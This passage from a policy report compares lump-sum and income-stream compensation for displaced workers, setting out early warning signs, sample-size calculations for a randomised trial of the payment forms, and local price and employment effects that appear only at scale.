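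If she never works again, she needs an income that can continue long after $256,000 would have run out. How society regards her may also affect her wellbeing. Dynan and colleagues cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job reported little change. The researchers concluded that retirement had brought the unemployed people's lives back into line with social norms. A fund might therefore do some good at no cost by calling a 62-year-old's payments an early pension. That label would be less convincing for a 45-year-old, who might benefit more from an offer of paid work.

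### Early signs that a scheme is failing

Bank balances, claims and payroll records can show some problems within a year or two, so a fund should not wait ten years for survey results before correcting an obvious mistake.

| Early sign | Likely problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients have used up money meant for later years within a year | Too much came at once, or debts were larger than expected | Pay new claimants more of the money monthly, and offer debt advice and hardship payments to people who have run out |
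| Claims fall far short of recorded layoffs | Confusing rules, short deadlines or slow processing | Enrol people automatically from payroll records and accept late claims |
| Workers sell future payments for much less than they are worth | The upfront payment is too small | Buy payments back at a fair rate and pay new claimants more upfront |
| Workers refuse jobs, or start them just after a review | Payments fall too sharply when earnings rise | Reduce payments gradually, or make more of the income fixed |

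Each sign needs a benchmark, because some of this behaviour is harmless. The hybrid's $28,500 is meant to be spent within months. Under the pure lump sum, the claims handler might reasonably spend $57,000 in the first year on her lost pay, debts and a move, leaving her about $200,000. If she had only $50,000 left and had not paid off her mortgage, the fund would have reason to worry.

Trade Adjustment Assistance suffered from low take-up, a problem that can be overlooked because it makes a scheme look cheap. A fund should compare its claims with the number of layoffs instead of with its budget. Delays can also be mistaken for a lack of demand. Anthropic points out that many American states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which struggled with the number of claims during the pandemic and took months to apply emergency extensions. If slow systems are causing the delays,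 advertising the scheme will only add to the backlog.

Workers can also turn a stream into a lump sum without losing money to a dealer by joining savings clubs like the Kenyan ones. If many workers joined, that would suggest they wanted larger payments, but the fund would not need to stop the clubs. Preventing sales that give a worker $20,000 for payments worth $64,000 is much more urgent.

It is hardest to tell whether people are refusing work to keep their benefits, since they may have no offers. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits are about to end, but Anthropic cites evidence that extended benefits did little to discourage job search during the Great Recession and the pandemic. The fund should look at vacancies before cutting payments. If employers are advertising plenty of suitable jobs and many recipients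 start work in the month after a review, the fund's rules are probably leading people to turn down work. If there are few vacancies, cutting payments would mostly make people poorer.

### A trial that changes only the form of payment

To learn which form of payment is best for wellbeing, a government would need to randomly assign displaced workers to different forms with the same present value, because none of these signs would answer that question.

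Testing twenty-year payments would take too long, so the trial could use compensation worth $100,000, paid over no more than five years. One group would receive $100,000 immediately, another $21,200 a year for five years, and a third $28,500 immediately and $15,200 a year for five years. The government would pay the yearly amounts in monthly instalments and keep paying people who found work. If payments stopped when someone took a job, the trial couldn't separate the effect of how the money is paid from the effect of losing it on finding work.

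The discount rate also matters less for a short stream. At a rate of 5% instead of 2%, the five-year stream would have to be 9% larger to match the lump sum, and a twenty-year stream 31% larger. Because a higher rate calls for a larger stream, it would not weaken a finding that people on the $21,200 stream did better than the lump-sum group, but it could weaken the opposite finding.

Before the draw, the trial team should ask everyone which form of payment they would prefer, as researchers did in Ethiopia. The team could then test whether people do better when they get the form they wanted. The trial's main weakness is that it would not test a twenty-year promise. This matters because people in Kenya behaved differently when they expected payments to last.

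#### How many people it needs

Researchers choose the size of a trial based on the difference they want to detect. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. With 80% power, a trial would detect a true difference of the chosen size four times out of five. If there were no true difference, a trial that tests at the 5% level would wrongly find one in about 1 in 20 cases.

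World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the standard formula for the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect:

Smallest difference = 2.8 × SD × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and SD is the standard deviation of the outcome after allowing for anything the researchers control for. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. If both groups have n people and d is the difference in standard deviations, the formula becomes

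n = 2 × (2.8/d)²

For a difference of 0.1 SD, dividing 2.8 by 0.1 gives 28, squaring that gives 784, and doubling the square gives 1,568. For 0.037 SD, the same steps give about 11,450.

| Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | About 400 |
| 0.1 SD | About 1,600 |
| 0.037 SD | About 11,500 |
| 0.0185 SD | About 46,000 |

The 0.037 SD is the gain in life satisfaction from winning an extra $100,000 in the Swedish lotteries. So even with 11,500 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference between the forms of payment only if it were at least as large as the effect of the money itself. Displaced workers may respond more strongly than lottery winners, but a finding of no difference would still not rule out a modest one. Satisfaction with finances would be easier to study because the lottery effect on it was larger, at 0.067 SD. Detecting a difference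 of that size would take about 3,500 people per group.

If 69% of participants answered the survey, as in Sweden, getting 11,500 answers per group would require about 50,000 participants across the three groups. Their compensation would cost $5 billion. A government that already planned to compensate them would pay extra only for the research. Five rounds of interviews at $200 each would cost $50 million, or 1% of the compensation. A trial designed to detect a difference of 0.1 SD would need about 7,000 participants and $700 million in compensation.

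Interviewing people before the first payment would reduce these sample sizes. People who are satisfied with their lives at the start tend to be satisfied later, so controlling for their first answer removes some of the variation in their later one. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.5, the trial would need a quarter fewer people.

Existing trials are much smaller. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. Thirty used random assignment and have published results on employment, but only four of those paid 500 people or more. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenResearch's trial, which had 1,000 recipients and a comparison group of 2,000. By the same formula, that trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.11 SD or more. The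 AI Dividend has at most 50 recipients, according to Gizmodo. If its organisers split them into two groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 SD or more.

Small trials can also mislead when they find a statistically significant effect. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that if the true effect on mental health had been 0.044 SD per $100,000, the highest figure consistent with their own results, three earlier lottery studies would have had only a 5% to 7% chance of detecting it. Any statistically significant result would have exaggerated the effect at least fivefold, with a 15% to 45% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

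#### When to ask the questions

Follow-up has to continue after the stream ends, because until then the groups have not received the same compensation. After two years, the lump-sum group would have received $100,000 and the stream group $42,400, with $63,600 still to come. The stream group might feel secure then but have to cut back in the sixth year, as Brazilian workers did when their unemployment benefits ended. Interviews after one, three, five, seven and ten years would show how people felt during the payments and how they coped after the payments ended.

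Researchers have managed to keep in touch with people for ten years. GiveDirectly searched for randomised studies in poorer countries that followed people for at least ten years after an aid programme ended, and found more such evidence for cash than for any other type of aid. Tax records could supply earnings for people who stop answering surveys, but not their life satisfaction.

Interviews should also be spread across the payment cycle, so that recent payments do not distort the comparison as they may have in Kenya. Suppose being paid raises life satisfaction by 0.1 SD for a week. If researchers interviewed everyone on the stream during that week, they would find a 0.1 SD advantage that was gone by the end of the month. If they spread the interviews evenly over the month, the payday effect would add only about 0.025 SD. Better still, they could randomly assign interview dates and compare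 people who had just been paid with people about to be paid. The problem would not arise after the fifth year, when payments would have ended.

### Effects that appear only at scale

A trial with 50,000 people spread across the United States would not change rents or wages anywhere, but a national scheme might. If a town of 50,000 lost 2,000 office jobs and each worker received $256,000, the town would get $512 million in lump sums, or about $10,000 per resident. With the pure stream, it would get $31 million in the first year, or about $630 per resident. If many recipients wanted to buy a house in the same few months, lump sums would be much more likely than the stream to push up house prices.

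*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in Kenya. At their peak, the payments equalled more than 15% of the local economy, yet prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Neighbouring households that received nothing were spending 13% more eighteen months after the payments began, largely because they earned more in wages. A trial that used those neighbours as its comparison group would have underestimated the benefits.

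The results for land differed from those for consumer goods. In the villages that Banerjee and colleagues studied, the reported value of households' land rose by more than the money they had received, although they had not bought more land. Some of the increase came from new buildings and other improvements, but some probably reflected higher prices for the same land. Wages for farm and building work also rose.

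*Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers* (Kim and VanVuren, 2026) uses a model to explain why prices barely rise in such experiments. A shopkeeper who spends half the day waiting for customers can serve twice as many without raising prices, and a village can buy goods from elsewhere. But prices rise once shopkeepers are busy all day, or once so many villages have received money that outside suppliers cannot keep up. A crowded American city has little spare housing and cannot import land, so the low inflation in Kenya is little reassurance about rents.

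Small trials can also give misleading results on employment. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, varied the share of young jobseekers who received job-search help across French cities. After eight months, those who received help were more likely to have a stable job, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. A compensation trial could have the same problem. If lump-sum recipients took longer to look for work, people receiving an income stream might get jobs that the lump-sum recipients would otherwise have taken. The trial would then show higher employment with the income stream, but some of that advantage would disappear if everybody received it.

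A government could measure some of these effects by randomly assigning whole areas to either lump sums or income streams for everyone displaced there. Egger and colleagues used a similar approach, paying eligible households in two thirds of the villages in some areas and one third in others. They found that a firm's sales depended on payments across the surrounding area as well as in its own village. An American trial should therefore use areas large enough that most people live, work and shop within the same one.

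Assigning whole areas requires more participants because people in the same place share the same job market. If 1% of the variation in life satisfaction came from differences between areas and each area had 100 participants, the trial would need about twice as many people. The trial would still miss effects that reach the whole country. The Kenyan money came from donors outside the region, but a national government would have to raise $256 billion from taxpayers or lenders. That could affect spending and interest rates everywhere, including in the comparison areas.
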